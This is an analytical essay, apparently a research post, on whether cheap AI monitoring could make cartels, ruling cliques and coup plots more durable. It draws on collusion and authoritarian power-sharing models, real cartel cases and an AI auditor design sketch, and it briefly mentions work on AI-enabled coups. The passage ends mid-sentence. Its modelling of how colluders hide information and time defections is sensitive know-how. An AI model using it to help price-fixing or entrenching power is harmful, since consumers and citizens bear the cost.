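# Would cheap AI monitoring make cartels, oligarchies and authoritarian coalitions last longer?

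## Why coalitions have to watch their own members

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to keep prices high or output low. It is a coalition, meaning a group whose members gain by acting together, in this case at the expense of outsiders. Other coalitions include cliques that rule countries without free elections and circles of officers planning coups. A member of any of these groups can often do better by breaking the agreement than by keeping it, as long as the others don't notice in time. Breaking the agreement is called defection, and it includes cheating secretly, leaving openly, staging a coup against the ruler and informing the authorities. To prevent defection, a coalition needs monitoring, meaning information on whether members are keeping the agreement. Gathering that information has been slow and costly. Artificial intelligence (AI) may make it cheap, and harmful coalitions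 might then last longer.

### A small price-fixing example

*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (Carlton and Peltzman, 2010) describes six firms that sell the same product to 60 buyers, each of whom wants one unit a week. The firms have agreed on a price, so buyers choose among them at random, and each firm sells about ten units a week. Adding a few invented prices shows why a firm would be tempted to cheat on the agreement.

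Suppose six firms in a cartel each sell ten units a week at $10, and each unit costs $6 to make. Each firm earns $40 a week. If one firm secretly cuts its price to $9 and takes two sales a week from each of its five rivals, it sells 20 units at a margin of $3 and earns $60. Each rival sells eight units and earns $32. The cheating firm gains $20 a week while the cartel as a whole loses $20, and every other member has the same incentive to cheat.

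The threat of retaliation might keep a firm from cheating. Suppose the others discover a price cut and respond with a price war, selling at cost for four weeks before going back to $10. The cheat loses four weeks of profit, or $160. If the others respond after one week, it has gained only $20 from cheating, but if they take nine weeks, it has gained $180, which is more than it loses. The time between a defection and the coalition's response is the detection lag, and in this example it determines whether cheating is profitable.

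Luck alone moves a firm's weekly sales in this market by about three units either way, so a one-week drop from ten to eight doesn't prove that anyone cheated. To tell cheating from luck, the firm would have to wait about nine weeks, until the shortfall had grown to twice the size of an ordinary run of bad luck. By chance, a firm gets fewer than eight customers in about one week in five. If it took every such week as proof of cheating, it would keep starting price wars over false alarms, which are signals that point to cheating when no one has cheated.

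### Ruling cliques and plotters

Few dictators control enough resources to govern alone, so they give allies such as generals, party officials or heads of powerful families a real share of offices, income or decisions. This arrangement is known as power-sharing. The ruler can break it by keeping more than the agreed share, and an ally can break it by joining a challenger. Svolik (2012) collected cases of authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. In the 303 cases where the manner of the fall was clear, regime insiders removed 205 leaders and popular uprisings removed 32. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, he traces the insiders' quarrels to the lack of an independent authority to enforce a bargain between the ruler and the allies, and to the constant option of violence as a last resort. Cartels also lack an outside enforcer, since no court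 will enforce an illegal price agreement.

The allies also face much the same problem as the firm with eight customers. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) models a ruler and allies who share the proceeds of joint rule. The proceeds are sometimes large and sometimes zero, and the ruler knows more about them than the allies do. An ally who receives nothing cannot tell whether there were no proceeds or the ruler kept them. The allies can punish the ruler only by rebelling, which is a crude response to a suspicion, and they have to discuss it in secret.

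Plotters are in a worse position than cartel members, because one member who talks may end a plot, while a cartel survives a member who cuts its price a little. Machiavelli observed in *The Prince* that a conspirator cannot act alone and has to find companions among malcontents, and that many had conspired but few had succeeded. In his longer treatment, *Of Conspiracies*, he found danger at every stage. If each of ten plotters has a 5 per cent chance of informing, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one informs is 40 per cent. Modern figures for coups show more success, but they cover only coups that were launched and leave out plots that fell apart earlier. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, puts the success rate for launched coups near one-half and argues that plotters move only once the odds justify the risk.

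### Stigler's argument

Cheating is one of three problems that cartels face, along with coordination and entry, according to Levenstein and Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). The firms must first agree on a price and on how to divide the reduced sales. They must then stop members from cheating. They must also keep outsiders from taking their customers, because high prices attract new competitors and encourage existing ones to expand. Loyalty among members won't win back customers who have gone to a newcomer.

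Economic theorists have nonetheless written mostly about cheating, going back to Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). Stigler assumed that firms in a concentrated industry would like to collude, and asked why they often fail. A member who secretly breaks the agreement earns more than one who keeps it, so the cartel has to enforce its terms. He argued that enforcement mostly means detecting cheating, because once rivals know of a price cut they match it, and the cut no longer wins any business. A cartel that detects cuts slowly can either set its price only a little above the competitive level, which leaves little to gain from cheating, or confine itself to the part of the market it can police.

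If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of discovering each secret discount, a firm that gives it to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of being exposed, and one that gives it to 1,000 is almost certain to be. Stigler concluded that cartels should hold up well when selling to many small buyers and badly when selling to a few large ones, because a firm can privately make a large buyer a single big concession. He also expected cartels to do well when selling to governments, which open sealed bids in public, so every bidder sees what the others offered. Carlton and Peltzman draw the general lesson that the faster sellers learn one another's prices, the less competition there is likely to be, contrary to the common intuition that openness helps competition.

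Stigler described two effective ways for a cartel to enforce its agreement. Firms could fix market shares, inspect one another's output and make those who sold too much compensate those who sold too little. Or they could assign each buyer to a single seller. Both leave evidence that antitrust authorities can find, so in his account antitrust law pushes firms back towards guessing from their own sales figures whether others are cheating.

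Levenstein and Suslow take Stigler to mean that cartels are fundamentally unstable, while Carlton and Peltzman take him to mean that a cartel holds if rivals can detect cheating quickly, because then nobody cheats. The second reading fits his article better, since he set out to explain why collusion works much better in some circumstances than in others. It is also the reading on which cheap monitoring should worry people. Stigler cautioned that although the literature was full of conspiracies destroyed by secret price-cutting, conspiracies that avoid this fate are less likely to be noticed.

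### Who watches whom

"Monitoring" can refer to quite different relationships, and AI would not affect them all in the same way.

Members of a coalition watch each other. Citric acid makers, who fixed prices from 1991 to 1995, exchanged monthly sales figures, and a company that exceeded its annual quota had to buy acid from one that had sold less than its own. European cartonboard producers reported their orders, production and sales to Fides, a Swiss company, which returned the combined totals. Both systems relied on what the firms chose to report. An AI monitor is a system that reads members' records, messages or movements and flags or punishes defection. In a cartel, it could read every invoice and email, compare them with shipping records, and match a member's price cut the same day. Modest improvements in detection would matter. If a firm gives secret discounts to 20 customers, raising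 the chance of detecting each discount from 1 to 5 per cent raises the chance of detecting at least one from 18 to 64 per cent.

Stigler pointed out that price-cutters disguise discounts as other kinds of better terms, and that inspecting sellers' accounts gives only limited assurance against this. He thought nothing could replace getting the prices from the buyers. A language model may well spot a disguised discount that an accountant would miss, but it can check only the records it is given, and the buyers have no reason to help.

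A ruler watches allies to learn which generals are meeting, who is moving money abroad and who has stopped returning calls. Rulers have traditionally used secret police for this, but the officers could themselves join a plot. With far fewer officers, AI could search all the communications of a few thousand senior people, combine them with travel and bank records, and suspend someone's access or command within minutes. It is less clear whether this would stabilize the whole coalition or only protect the ruler, because the allies also need to watch the ruler and may have no comparable tool.

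Regimes use cameras, phone records and automatic reading of messages mostly to watch the population, and much of the public debate about AI and dictatorship is about this kind of surveillance. But the people being watched never joined the coalition, so protesting is not defection. Protesters are closer to a cartel's new competitors than to a member who cheats. An uprising from outside can still succeed once part of the regime defects, as happened in Romania in December 1989. As protests spread across the country, the army stopped using force against the crowds, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days.

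### The claim as a chain

The worry that AI will make harmful coalitions last longer depends on four separate propositions.

1. Monitoring was the binding limit. Coalitions broke up, or never formed, because members could not find out soon enough who was cheating.
2. AI loosens that limit, even when members are trying to hide what they do.
3. The coalition can act on what it learns. It has a punishment that deters the cheat without wrecking the coalition, and members trust the AI's findings enough to use it.
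4. Nothing else breaks the coalition first, such as new competitors, a quarrel over shares, an antitrust case or a popular revolt.

If any one of these propositions fails, cheaper monitoring does little to make a coalition last longer. The first is open to serious doubt, even though it sounds the safest, because Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating or poor monitoring only occasionally broke up real cartels. Their finding doesn't rule it out, though. Firms that expect cheating to ruin an agreement won't take the legal risk of making one, as Carlton and Peltzman note, and cartels that never formed are missing from the evidence on how cartels end. Cheap monitoring could therefore lead to new cartels without making existing ones last longer.

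The third proposition is easy to overlook. In the six-firm example, a four-week price war costs each of the five honest firms as much as it costs the cheater. An ally who learns for certain that the ruler is stealing can still threaten only rebellion.

### Who has raised the worry

The most direct warning comes from people who want such tools built. In April 2026, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research organisation concerned with how society will handle advanced AI, published *Design sketches: defense-favoured coordination tech* with Oly Sourbut, Lizka Vaintrob and Rose Hadshar. The piece describes ways AI could help groups negotiate, settle disputes and hold each other to their commitments.

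One of the sketches, confidential monitoring, is close to what Stigler's cartels lacked. Two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor goes through all of one party's data and requests anything that seems to be missing. It then sends both parties its conclusions, along with how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Afterwards the operator deletes the data. In more ambitious versions, the parties could verify the hardware and software themselves instead of trusting an operator. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard this as one of the harder technologies on their list, because the useful versions need very high reliability and the audited party may feed the system false records.

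An honest business would value being able to prove a claim without opening its books to a competitor. A cartel would value that too, and the deletion of the data even more. Stigler's firms avoided mutual inspection largely because it left evidence behind, and an auditor that reports only "within quota" or "over quota" would leave much less of it. The paper warns that confidential coordination tools in particular could serve price-setting, crime rings and coup plots, and it mentions collusion among AI companies as one possibility. It still favours going ahead with carefully chosen versions, arguing that the benefits are large, that someone will probably build the tools anyway, and that the rest of society could use them to organise against abuse. It doesn't estimate how these effects balance out and calls the question open.

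People in much the same circle have given related warnings. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that surveillance and control technologies could help small groups or authoritarian leaders entrench themselves. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers the possibility that AI replaces the soldiers and officials that every dictator now depends on. Both are arguments about what could happen, and their agreement adds little evidence because their authors work closely together.

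People also have high hopes for the same tools. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), the overview of the series, describes the hope that technology will let people trust agreements nobody can enforce today, most obviously international treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. A state that signed and secretly carried on might gain a decisive lead, so each signatory, like each of the six firms, would need to know what the others were doing but be reluctant to show its own work. An AI auditor that could reassure the signatories could also reassure a cartel, and a rule that simply made such auditors unreliable or illegal would take them away from both.

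## Models of cartels: when better monitoring helps and when it hurts

Economists usually model a cartel as a repeated game, in which the same firms interact over many periods and each can respond to what the others did earlier. The simplest version shows how much a cartel gains from detecting cheating sooner. More realistic versions add luck, changing demand and private knowledge, and in some of them extra information weakens the cartel.

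### How long a lag a cartel can tolerate

Suppose n equal firms share an industry's profit by charging an agreed price. A firm that undercuts the others very slightly takes the whole profit until they find out L years later. The agreement then collapses for good, and competition drives everyone's profit to zero. Let d be the yearly discount factor, the value today of a dollar received a year from now.

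Everything the industry will earn after L years is worth d^L times its whole future profit, so the first L years account for the remaining share, 1 − d^L. A cheat collects that share. An honest member collects 1/n of the whole. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when 1/n ≥ 1 − d^L, or

d^L ≥ 1 − 1/n.

If the others respond after exactly one period, the condition becomes d ≥ (n − 1)/n. In the model in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025), collusion is impossible when d is below this same limit.

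At an interest rate of 10 per cent, d is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Two firms can then tolerate a lag of about 7.3 years, six firms about 23 months, and twenty firms about six and a half months. The same formula gives the largest cartel that holds together at a given lag.

| Detection lag | Largest stable cartel |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 firms |
| 1 year | 11 firms |
| 6 months | 21 firms |
| 1 month | 126 firms |
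| 1 week | about 550 firms |
| 1 day | about 3,800 firms |

Halving the time it takes to detect a price cut roughly doubles the number of firms that can collude. A cartel of two or three large producers needs very little monitoring, because each has so much to lose that it will keep to the agreement even if the others would take years to notice it cheating. Faster detection would help far more in a trade with dozens or hundreds of sellers, where each member's share is small and a cheat can multiply its profit many times over.

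These figures depend on strong assumptions. One is that a cheat takes the entire market. A firm with a small factory could not do that, and a cheat that gains less is easier to deter. Two other assumptions make cheating easier to deter. The first is that the punishment lasts for ever. Firms that go back to cooperating after a few weeks, like the six in the earlier example, need to catch a cheat much sooner. The second is that members expect the cartel to go on indefinitely if nobody cheats. If they think it has a 20 per cent chance each year of ending for another reason, such as an antitrust case, two firms can tolerate a lag of only 2.2 years and twenty less than two months. With that risk, cutting the lag from six months to a day raises the largest membership from 6 to about 1,100.

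The formula also leaves out coordination and entry, the other two problems on Levenstein and Suslow's list. Thousands of firms would struggle to agree on a price, and a trade with thousands of sellers is usually easy to enter. The figure of 3,800 therefore means only that cheating would no longer prevent such a cartel.

### False alarms and price wars

The formula assumes that members always detect cheating once the lag has passed and never detect it by mistake. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that have only a noisy signal, which depends partly on what members do and partly on luck. Each firm chooses its own output and sees the market price, but not its rivals' output. A low price may mean that another firm produced too much or that demand was weak.

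The firms deal with this by agreeing on a trigger price. They restrict output while the market price stays above it. When the price falls below it, they start a price war, in which they all produce as much as they would without an agreement for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. If the firms have chosen the trigger price and the length of the war well, the expected loss from a price war just offsets the gain.

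In this model, price wars break out whenever demand is weak enough, even though no firm cheats. Every firm knows that weak demand is to blame, but they fight anyway because forgiving low prices would make overproducing safe. Green and Porter argued that repeated price wars could therefore be part of a working cartel. Observers had taken them as a sign that firms kept trying and failing to form one, and had concluded that antitrust authorities had no need to step in.

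A simplified version, in which one alarm ends the cartel permanently, shows what better signals are worth. Let cooperation bring each member 1 per period, let the discount factor be 0.95 per period, and let members earn nothing after an alarm. The alarm goes off with probability a when everyone is honest and with the higher probability b when someone cheats. Membership is then worth

V = 1 / (1 − d(1 − a)).

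A member who cheats once gains g and raises the chance of losing V next period by b − a. The cartel can therefore deter cheating as long as g is no more than d(b − a)V.

| Alarm rate, all honest | Alarm rate, one cheating | Average life of an honest cartel | Largest gain deterred | Largest membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 10 periods | 1.3 | 2 |
| 10% | 90% | 10 periods | 5.2 | 6 |
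| 1% | 30% | 100 periods | 4.6 | 5 |
| 1% | 90% | 100 periods | 14.2 | 15 |
| 0% | 100% | no limit | 19 | 20 |

The last column again assumes that a cheating firm takes the whole market, so in a cartel of n firms it gains n − 1 times its own share. With perfect signals, the limit is 20 firms, as in the basic condition.

Reducing false alarms helps about as much as catching more cheats, and only fewer false alarms make a cartel last longer when nobody cheats. A monitor that raises too many false alarms could do harm. If it caught 90 per cent of cheating but also raised the alarm in 30 per cent of periods when nobody cheated, the cartel could deter cheating only when the gain from it was at most 1.7, and would survive for about three periods on average. An AI monitor would have to avoid false alarms as well as catch cheating, especially if members punish every alarm with a price war that hurts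 them all.

Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved a general version of the claim that better signals help. He used the statistician David Blackwell's standard, under which one signal is better than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second. When the signal improves in this sense, the set of payoffs that the players can sustain expands. Firms could always agree to act on a noisier version of the better signal, so they lose none of the arrangements they had before.

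This reasoning works when all the firms see the same signal and base their behaviour on it. The cartel can't make a firm ignore useful information that only that firm has. Information about the market, rather than about members' conduct, raises a further problem because a member can use it to decide when to cheat.

### Forecasts that tell members when to cheat

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, illustrate the problem using two sellers who each fill a cart with ice cream or umbrellas before going to a park. Ice cream sells on sunny days and umbrellas on rainy ones, and the price falls if both bring the same thing. Without a weather forecast, one can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each expects half the monopoly profit. With a forecast, both bring whatever suits the weather and split a smaller profit. The sellers know the same amount about each other's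 conduct in both cases.

Rotemberg and Saloner found a similar effect in cartels in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986). In their model, firms see demand before they set prices. During a boom, a firm gains more by undercutting the cartel's price, but the punishment, the loss of ordinary future profit, stays the same. So the cartel has to lower its price during booms to keep its members loyal.

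In one example, six firms have no production costs and a discount factor of 0.875 per period. Demand in each period is equally likely to be weak, normal or strong, and at a price of p dollars customers buy 6 − p, 10 − p or 14 − p units. A monopolist who knew the state of demand would charge $3, $5 or $7 and earn $9, $25 or $49.

If the six firms know the state of demand, they can't keep the price at $7 in a boom. A firm that undercut it would earn $49 at once, while keeping to the agreed price is worth at most about $40 to it. They have to drop the boom price to about $2.60, which is lower than the price they charge when demand is weak, and their joint profit averages $21.25 per period. If they don't know the state of demand, they charge $5 all the time and average $25, so the extra information costs the cartel 15 per cent of its profit. More patient firms, with a discount factor of 0.9,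 can keep the boom price at $7 and average $27.67 when they know the state of demand.

Miklós-Thal and Tucker's 2019 model, described in their *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2024), applies this reasoning to pricing software. Better forecasts raise profit by letting sellers fit prices to demand, but they also make undercutting more tempting when forecast demand is high. Very patient sellers can hold the monopoly price however accurate their forecasts are, while moderately patient sellers can't once forecasts become too accurate. Miklós-Thal and Tucker conclude that fears about forecasting algorithms and collusion may be overblown. But sellers in their model can still collude at a lower price when they expect high demand, so the result limits how much a cartel can charge and doesn't imply that it will break up.

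*Reduced Demand Uncertainty and the Sustainability of Collusion* (O'Connor and Wilson, 2019) builds on Green and Porter's model instead. Two firms sell the same product and see only their own sales. Demand can suffer two independent setbacks. Either one reduces it, and both together eliminate it. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether both setbacks occurred or its rival undercut it, so zero sales always trigger a price war of fixed length.

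O'Connor and Wilson then give both firms an AI that predicts one of the setbacks perfectly. If the AI rules out that setback and a firm still sells nothing, its rival must have cheated and can be punished. Knowing demand also lets the firms set more profitable prices, but it shows each firm when a price cut would be most profitable. Depending on how likely each setback is, the AI can make collusion possible or destroy it. It tends to destroy collusion when the setback it predicts is much more likely than the one it can't predict.

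The cases in which AI destroys collusion depend on the assumption that firms insist on the most profitable price for each forecast. When O'Connor and Wilson let firms accept less profitable prices, they found no case in which AI ended collusion that had been sustainable before. Consumers still gained in some cases, because the collusive prices were lower. This was a numerical search using linear demand, so the result may not hold in every market, but it agrees with the six-firm example. Better forecasts may force a cartel to lower its prices, but they are much less likely to end it.

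The problem would also shrink if AI made punishment faster. A period in the six-firm example lasts as long as a firm can cheat without being punished. At 10 per cent interest, a discount factor of 0.875 corresponds to a lag of about 17 months. If the six firms responded within a month, they could charge $7 in every boom. Combining the two calculations suggests that cartels close to the largest size their detection lag allows would still have to cut prices in booms, and these are also the large cartels that stand to gain most from quick detection.

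### Watching closely but reporting rarely

Members can also do better when they learn about each other's conduct after a delay. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce showed this in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991), using a model where partners see only noisy signals of one another's effort.

Suppose honest cooperation again brings each member 1 per period, and cheating brings an extra 0.2. The alarm goes off in 10 per cent of honest periods and 30 per cent of periods with cheating. If the members review the signal every period, a price war in which each member loses 1 is enough to deter cheating, because cheating raises the chance of war by 20 percentage points. Each member then loses an average of 0.1 per period to false alarms.

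Now suppose they review two periods together and fight only if the alarm went off in both. The chance of that is 1 per cent if everyone is honest and 3 per cent if someone cheats once. The war has to cost ten times as much to deter cheating, but it is ten times rarer and can happen only once every two periods, so the average cost falls to 0.05 per period. (The calculation ignores the small effect of discounting between the two periods.)

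The saving disappears if members learn the first period's result immediately. After a clean first period, there can be no price war at the next review, so every member can cheat in the second period without risking one. The cartel therefore needs someone to withhold the results until the review.

An AI monitor could therefore read invoices continuously but report to members only once a quarter. Waiting helps by reducing the number of price wars over false alarms, so how much it helps depends on the monitor's accuracy. It also depends on how the cartel punishes cheating. The result of Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce covers arrangements in which all the partners suffer alike, and Green and Porter likewise assumed that firms could not single out a suspect. If a monitor could identify the cheat, the cartel could use a compensation scheme like the one Stigler described, and a mistake would move money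 between members without reducing their total.

### Cartels that kept secrets from their own members

Some real cartels have deliberately limited what their members could learn about one another. In the 1990s, makers of isostatic graphite, a material used in electrodes and semiconductor production, fixed prices in Europe. At their Italian meetings, they passed around a calculator, and each representative secretly added the company's sales. Everyone could see the final total but not their rivals' figures, so each firm could work out only its own market share.

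The European makers of copper plumbing tubes, who colluded from 1988 to 2001, also came to share less detail over time. At first one person collected each producer's delivery figures in a spreadsheet. From January 1998 the producers reported to a statistical bureau, which returned only totals, although by then they were cooperating more closely and had a better system for exchanging data. The economist Joseph Harrington, who surveyed such cases in 2006, wrote that the reason for this privacy was unclear.

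Sugaya and Wolitzky offered an explanation in their 2018 paper. Many of these cartels divided the market, and each firm agreed to stay out of the others' home territories. A firm can usually tell when a rival has started selling to its customers, so it doesn't need the rival's sales figures to detect cheating or to set its own price at home. But it could use those figures to see which foreign territory currently has strong demand, and therefore where cheating would be most profitable. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that, under these assumptions, firms with more precise information about each other have to be more patient to sustain the agreement.

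In another of the paper's examples, invasions are harder to notice and members face a trade-off, because the same information that exposes intruders also shows where demand is strong. With no information, an intruder who fails to win any sales goes unnoticed, so it risks nothing by trying. With full information, a firm invades only when it is sure to succeed. With partial information, an intruder may be caught without having sold anything, and the cartel is easiest to sustain. Sugaya and Wolitzky also found that privacy can help when demand and costs never change, because the members' own pattern of prices can make some moments better for cheating than others. Their proof of this covers only discount factors from 0.148 to 0.149, although they say a more complicated arrangement would widen that range.

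The historical evidence for their explanation is suggestive at best. Three of the four cartels they identify as having relied heavily on blurred data also divided the market by territory or customer, compared with 10 of the 20 others in Harrington's survey. They acknowledge that the difference is not statistically significant. Another possible explanation is that firms were more willing to hand over their figures when rivals would not see them.

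A bidding ring in the Japanese town of Kumatori left a clearer record, because the case went to court. Local building contractors took turns winning the town's sealed-bid auctions, and the chosen winner normally bid only slightly less than the others. In *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2021) studied what changed in August 2006, when the town invited five ring members to bid on a housing complex about 17 times the size of their usual projects.

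The head of the contractors' association, whose own company was to win, had the detailed plans collected from the other bidders right after the site briefing. The bidders got the plans back the day before the auction, too late to estimate the cost properly. The ring usually told members what to bid two days ahead, but this time its vice-director waited until the day itself, when he showed each of them a slip of paper with a figure above 700 million yen. He didn't tell them the winner's bid, which was 630 million. The gap between the lowest two bids was about 11 per cent of the town's maximum price, compared with an average of under 1 per cent in the other auctions. According to the court, the ring's leaders set the losing bids that high to make the winning bid hard for the others to guess.

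The secrecy made cheating riskier. It wasn't needed to catch a cheat, since everyone would have seen at once who had won. Suppose a designated loser values its future in the ring at 400, and the town will pay at most 600, both measured as profit above cost. If the loser knows the winning bid, that bid can't exceed 400, because the loser would undercut anything higher. Suppose instead that the bid is secret, and the winner bids 600 two times out of three and otherwise picks a lower figure at random, so that the bid is above 500 four times out of five. A loser who bids just under 600 wins two times in three, and one who bids 500 wins four times in five. Either way the expected gain is 400, no more than the loser would forfeit by cheating. The winning bid now averages about 560.

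In the journal version, Kawai and colleagues fit their model to the ring's bids and estimate that random secret bids could raise the firms' profits by about 56 per cent. This is a model estimate, and the ring is known to have taken these precautions in only one auction. But this case is better evidence than the correlation among the European cartels, because the court explained the motive.

### A monitor that knows more than the members

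In Kumatori, one person knew the winning bid and told the others only what they needed to know to make their own bids. Software can also be used this way. RealPage, an American company, collects rents and occupancy figures from landlords and recommends what each should charge. The US Department of Justice and eight states sued it in August 2024, alleging that it used competitors' sensitive information to reduce competition. Sugaya and Wolitzky, who include this case among their examples, asked in their 2025 paper what an intermediary should tell a cartel if only the intermediary can see the state of demand and it wants to maximise the members' joint profit.

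When the firms sell identical products, the best policy is to reveal demand when it is low and hide it when it is high. In the six-firm example, the intermediary would announce weak demand and recommend $3. Otherwise it would say only that demand wasn't weak, and recommend $6. The firms would then consider normal and strong demand equally likely. A firm that undercut the $6 price would make $36 on average, less than the $37.50 that loyalty is worth, so none would undercut. Joint profit would average $27, compared with $25 for firms that know nothing about demand and $21.25 for firms that know everything about it.

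Buyers lose from this arrangement. In normal times the $6 price is higher than the $5 a monopolist would charge, because lowering it would reveal that the remaining periods are booms. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, at every level of demand, collusive prices are at least as high as they would be if the members saw everything. The comforting result about forecasts and undercutting therefore holds only when the software passes on all its information.

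Their other results are less alarming. A more accurate intermediary hurts buyers when demand varies, but when costs vary, it can help them if the firms would have colluded anyway. If the firms' products differ, the best policy can be to reveal the strongest booms and accept lower prices during them. Selective disclosure also doesn't change the basic limit on membership. Whatever the intermediary tells them, n firms can't collude if the discount factor is below (n − 1)/n. To bring more firms into a cartel, AI would have to shorten the detection lag or improve the signal of cheating.

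The 2025 model doesn't cover that kind of monitoring because it assumes that firms see one another's prices perfectly. Sugaya and Wolitzky leave for later work the possibility that the algorithm also helps with monitoring. We can therefore only infer whether a trusted AI monitor could give a cartel the benefits of close observation without the drawbacks.

The models give some reason to think that AI monitoring could help cartels last longer. In each case where information weakens a cartel, it does so because the members have it, not because the monitor does. An auditor like the one in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' sketch could tell the members only its verdict and hold back the sales figures, demand forecasts and bids that would help a cheat. This shared verdict is close to the public signal in Kandori's theorem, so making it more accurate should help the cartel. People have already done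 similar work. According to Harrington, industry groups and accounting firms audited members of the vitamin, plasterboard and citric acid cartels, and in the plasterboard case an independent consultant took each firm's figures in confidence and gave back only the total.

Even a short verdict can reveal information about demand. If the monitor reports that one member has sold more than its quota, the others learn that demand in its territory may be strong. The members would also have to trust whoever runs the system, whose interests may differ from theirs. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that a company selling pricing software may earn most by widening the profit gap between its customers and everyone else, rather than by maximising the cartel's profit.

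The monitor also can't control what members learn on their own. A firm that has agreed not to be told about demand can still buy its own forecasting software, and using it needn't break any term of the cartel's agreement. O'Connor and Wilson describe a situation in which two colluding firms would both be better off without such software, but each may gain by adopting it if the other doesn't, so both may end up with it. To keep its members ignorant of demand, the cartel would have to ban the software and detect any member that used it anyway.

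## Models of ruling coalitions: who watches whom

A cartel can hire an accountant who answers to all its members, but a dictator usually commands the monitors and may also be the one breaking the agreement. The stakes are also higher in a dictatorship, because a firm that cheats gains some extra sales, while a general who stages a successful coup takes the whole state and decides what happens to the old ruler. Cheating in a ruling clique doesn't lower a market price as it can in a cartel, so the other members have to rely on rumours, budgets and the state of the economy.

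Political scientists have therefore had to change the models they borrowed from economics. Scott Gehlbach has described a model he was developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja in which a dictator's right-hand man can try to become the dictator, an option employees rarely have in models of firms. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) reviewed the earlier models and found that the people in them repeatedly face two problems: some know things that others don't, and nobody can make a binding promise. Cheap monitoring gives people more information, but it doesn't by itself make promises binding.

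### Allies who cannot see what the ruler does

In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), Svolik models a ruler who may try to gain power at the allies' expense. The allies deter this by threatening a coup, but they observe the ruler's actions imperfectly. As long as they can carry out the threat, the regime is a contested dictatorship. A ruler who gets away with enough power grabs becomes too strong to remove, and the regime becomes an established dictatorship.

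Noticing a power grab therefore helps the allies only if they do so before the ruler becomes too strong. Suppose a ruler needs five grabs to reach that point, such as taking over the army payroll or replacing the head of the guard. If the allies have a 30 per cent chance of noticing each one, the ruler has a 17 per cent chance of completing all five unseen. Raising the allies' chance to 90 per cent cuts the ruler's to 1 in 100,000.

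In Boix and Svolik's model, allies who receive nothing can't tell whether the treasury is empty or the ruler is stealing. Regular institutions, such as a party committee, council or parliament, let the allies learn what there is to share, so they needn't rebel whenever they receive nothing. This works only while the allies are strong enough to punish a ruler who ignores the institutions, and rulers abandon these institutions when power within the coalition shifts markedly. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of the field by Egorov and Sonin (2026), cites research in which a ruler chooses transparency to strengthen a power-sharing agreement or to discourage challenges from inside the regime.

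Without such institutions, allies may treat a bad economy as evidence against the ruler. *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* models a ruler whose policies affect short-run economic performance but can't be observed directly. The threat of a coup disciplines the ruler, and coups are more likely in recessions. In the paper's data, a recession in the previous year raises the probability of a coup attempt by 47 per cent. These coups resemble the price wars that weak demand sets off in Green and Porter's model. But a recession also leaves a ruler with less money to pay soldiers, so the figure doesn't show how many of these coups were responses to false alarms.

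### A court where supporters compare notes

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, asks how a leader can persuade anyone to fight for a reward that comes later. A leader needs captains to defeat rivals for power. Each captain makes a sacrifice by fighting and expects a steady income after victory. But once they have fought and won, the leader is tempted not to pay them.

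In Myerson's numerical example, the ruler collects 90 a year, each battle costs a captain 5, and a new challenger arrives every five years on average. Myerson compares rulers who differ only in what their captains can learn and do. An absolute ruler deals with each captain separately, and the captains don't talk to one another. With 30 captains on the going wage of 2.5 a year, this ruler would gain most by keeping about 21 and cheating the rest, because the 21 wouldn't find out. Captains foresee this, so an absolute ruler can't recruit anyone when rivals have more than about 12 captains.

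When the captains meet at court, a ruler who cheats one of them loses the support of all. If all they can do is stay home when the next challenger arrives, the ruler still cannot recruit anyone against rivals with more than about 16 captains. If they can depose the ruler immediately, each contender for power recruits 30 captains.

Sharing information achieves little on its own because the ruler gains so much by cheating. An honest ruler with 30 captains pays them a total of 75 a year and keeps 15, which has a present value of 100 at Myerson's 5 per cent discount rate. A ruler who stopped paying them would keep all 90 a year until the next challenger arrived, which has a present value of 360.

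Fewer challengers would weaken the captains further. When captains can only withhold support and the ruler and challenger are evenly matched, the ruler can credibly promise the captains at most 40 per cent of the income if a challenger comes every five years, and at most about 8 per cent if one comes every hundred years. A ruler who used surveillance to stop challengers from emerging would therefore have less reason to keep paying the captains.

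In Myerson's model, leaders want a court that can depose them, because without one nobody would fight for them. But they want it most while they are still seeking power. In *Accessing the State*, Meng similarly argues that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state, which empowers potential challengers.

### What changes when one side sees more

A small calculation can separate the effect of allies watching the ruler from the effect of the ruler watching the allies. In this example, the coalition earns 1 per period, of which the allies are due a share S and the ruler keeps 1 − S. A ruler who cheats keeps everything for that period. As in the earlier cartel example, an alarm goes off with probability a when the ruler is honest and b when the ruler cheats, and the discount factor is d.

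After an alarm, the allies rebel and win with probability r. If they win, the ruler gets nothing from then on. If they lose, the ruler purges them and keeps everything. A rebellion thus replaces the ruler's share of 1 − S with a gamble worth 1 − r per period, a loss of r − S for as long as the agreement would have lasted. Cheating gains S now and makes this loss more likely. It doesn't pay as long as

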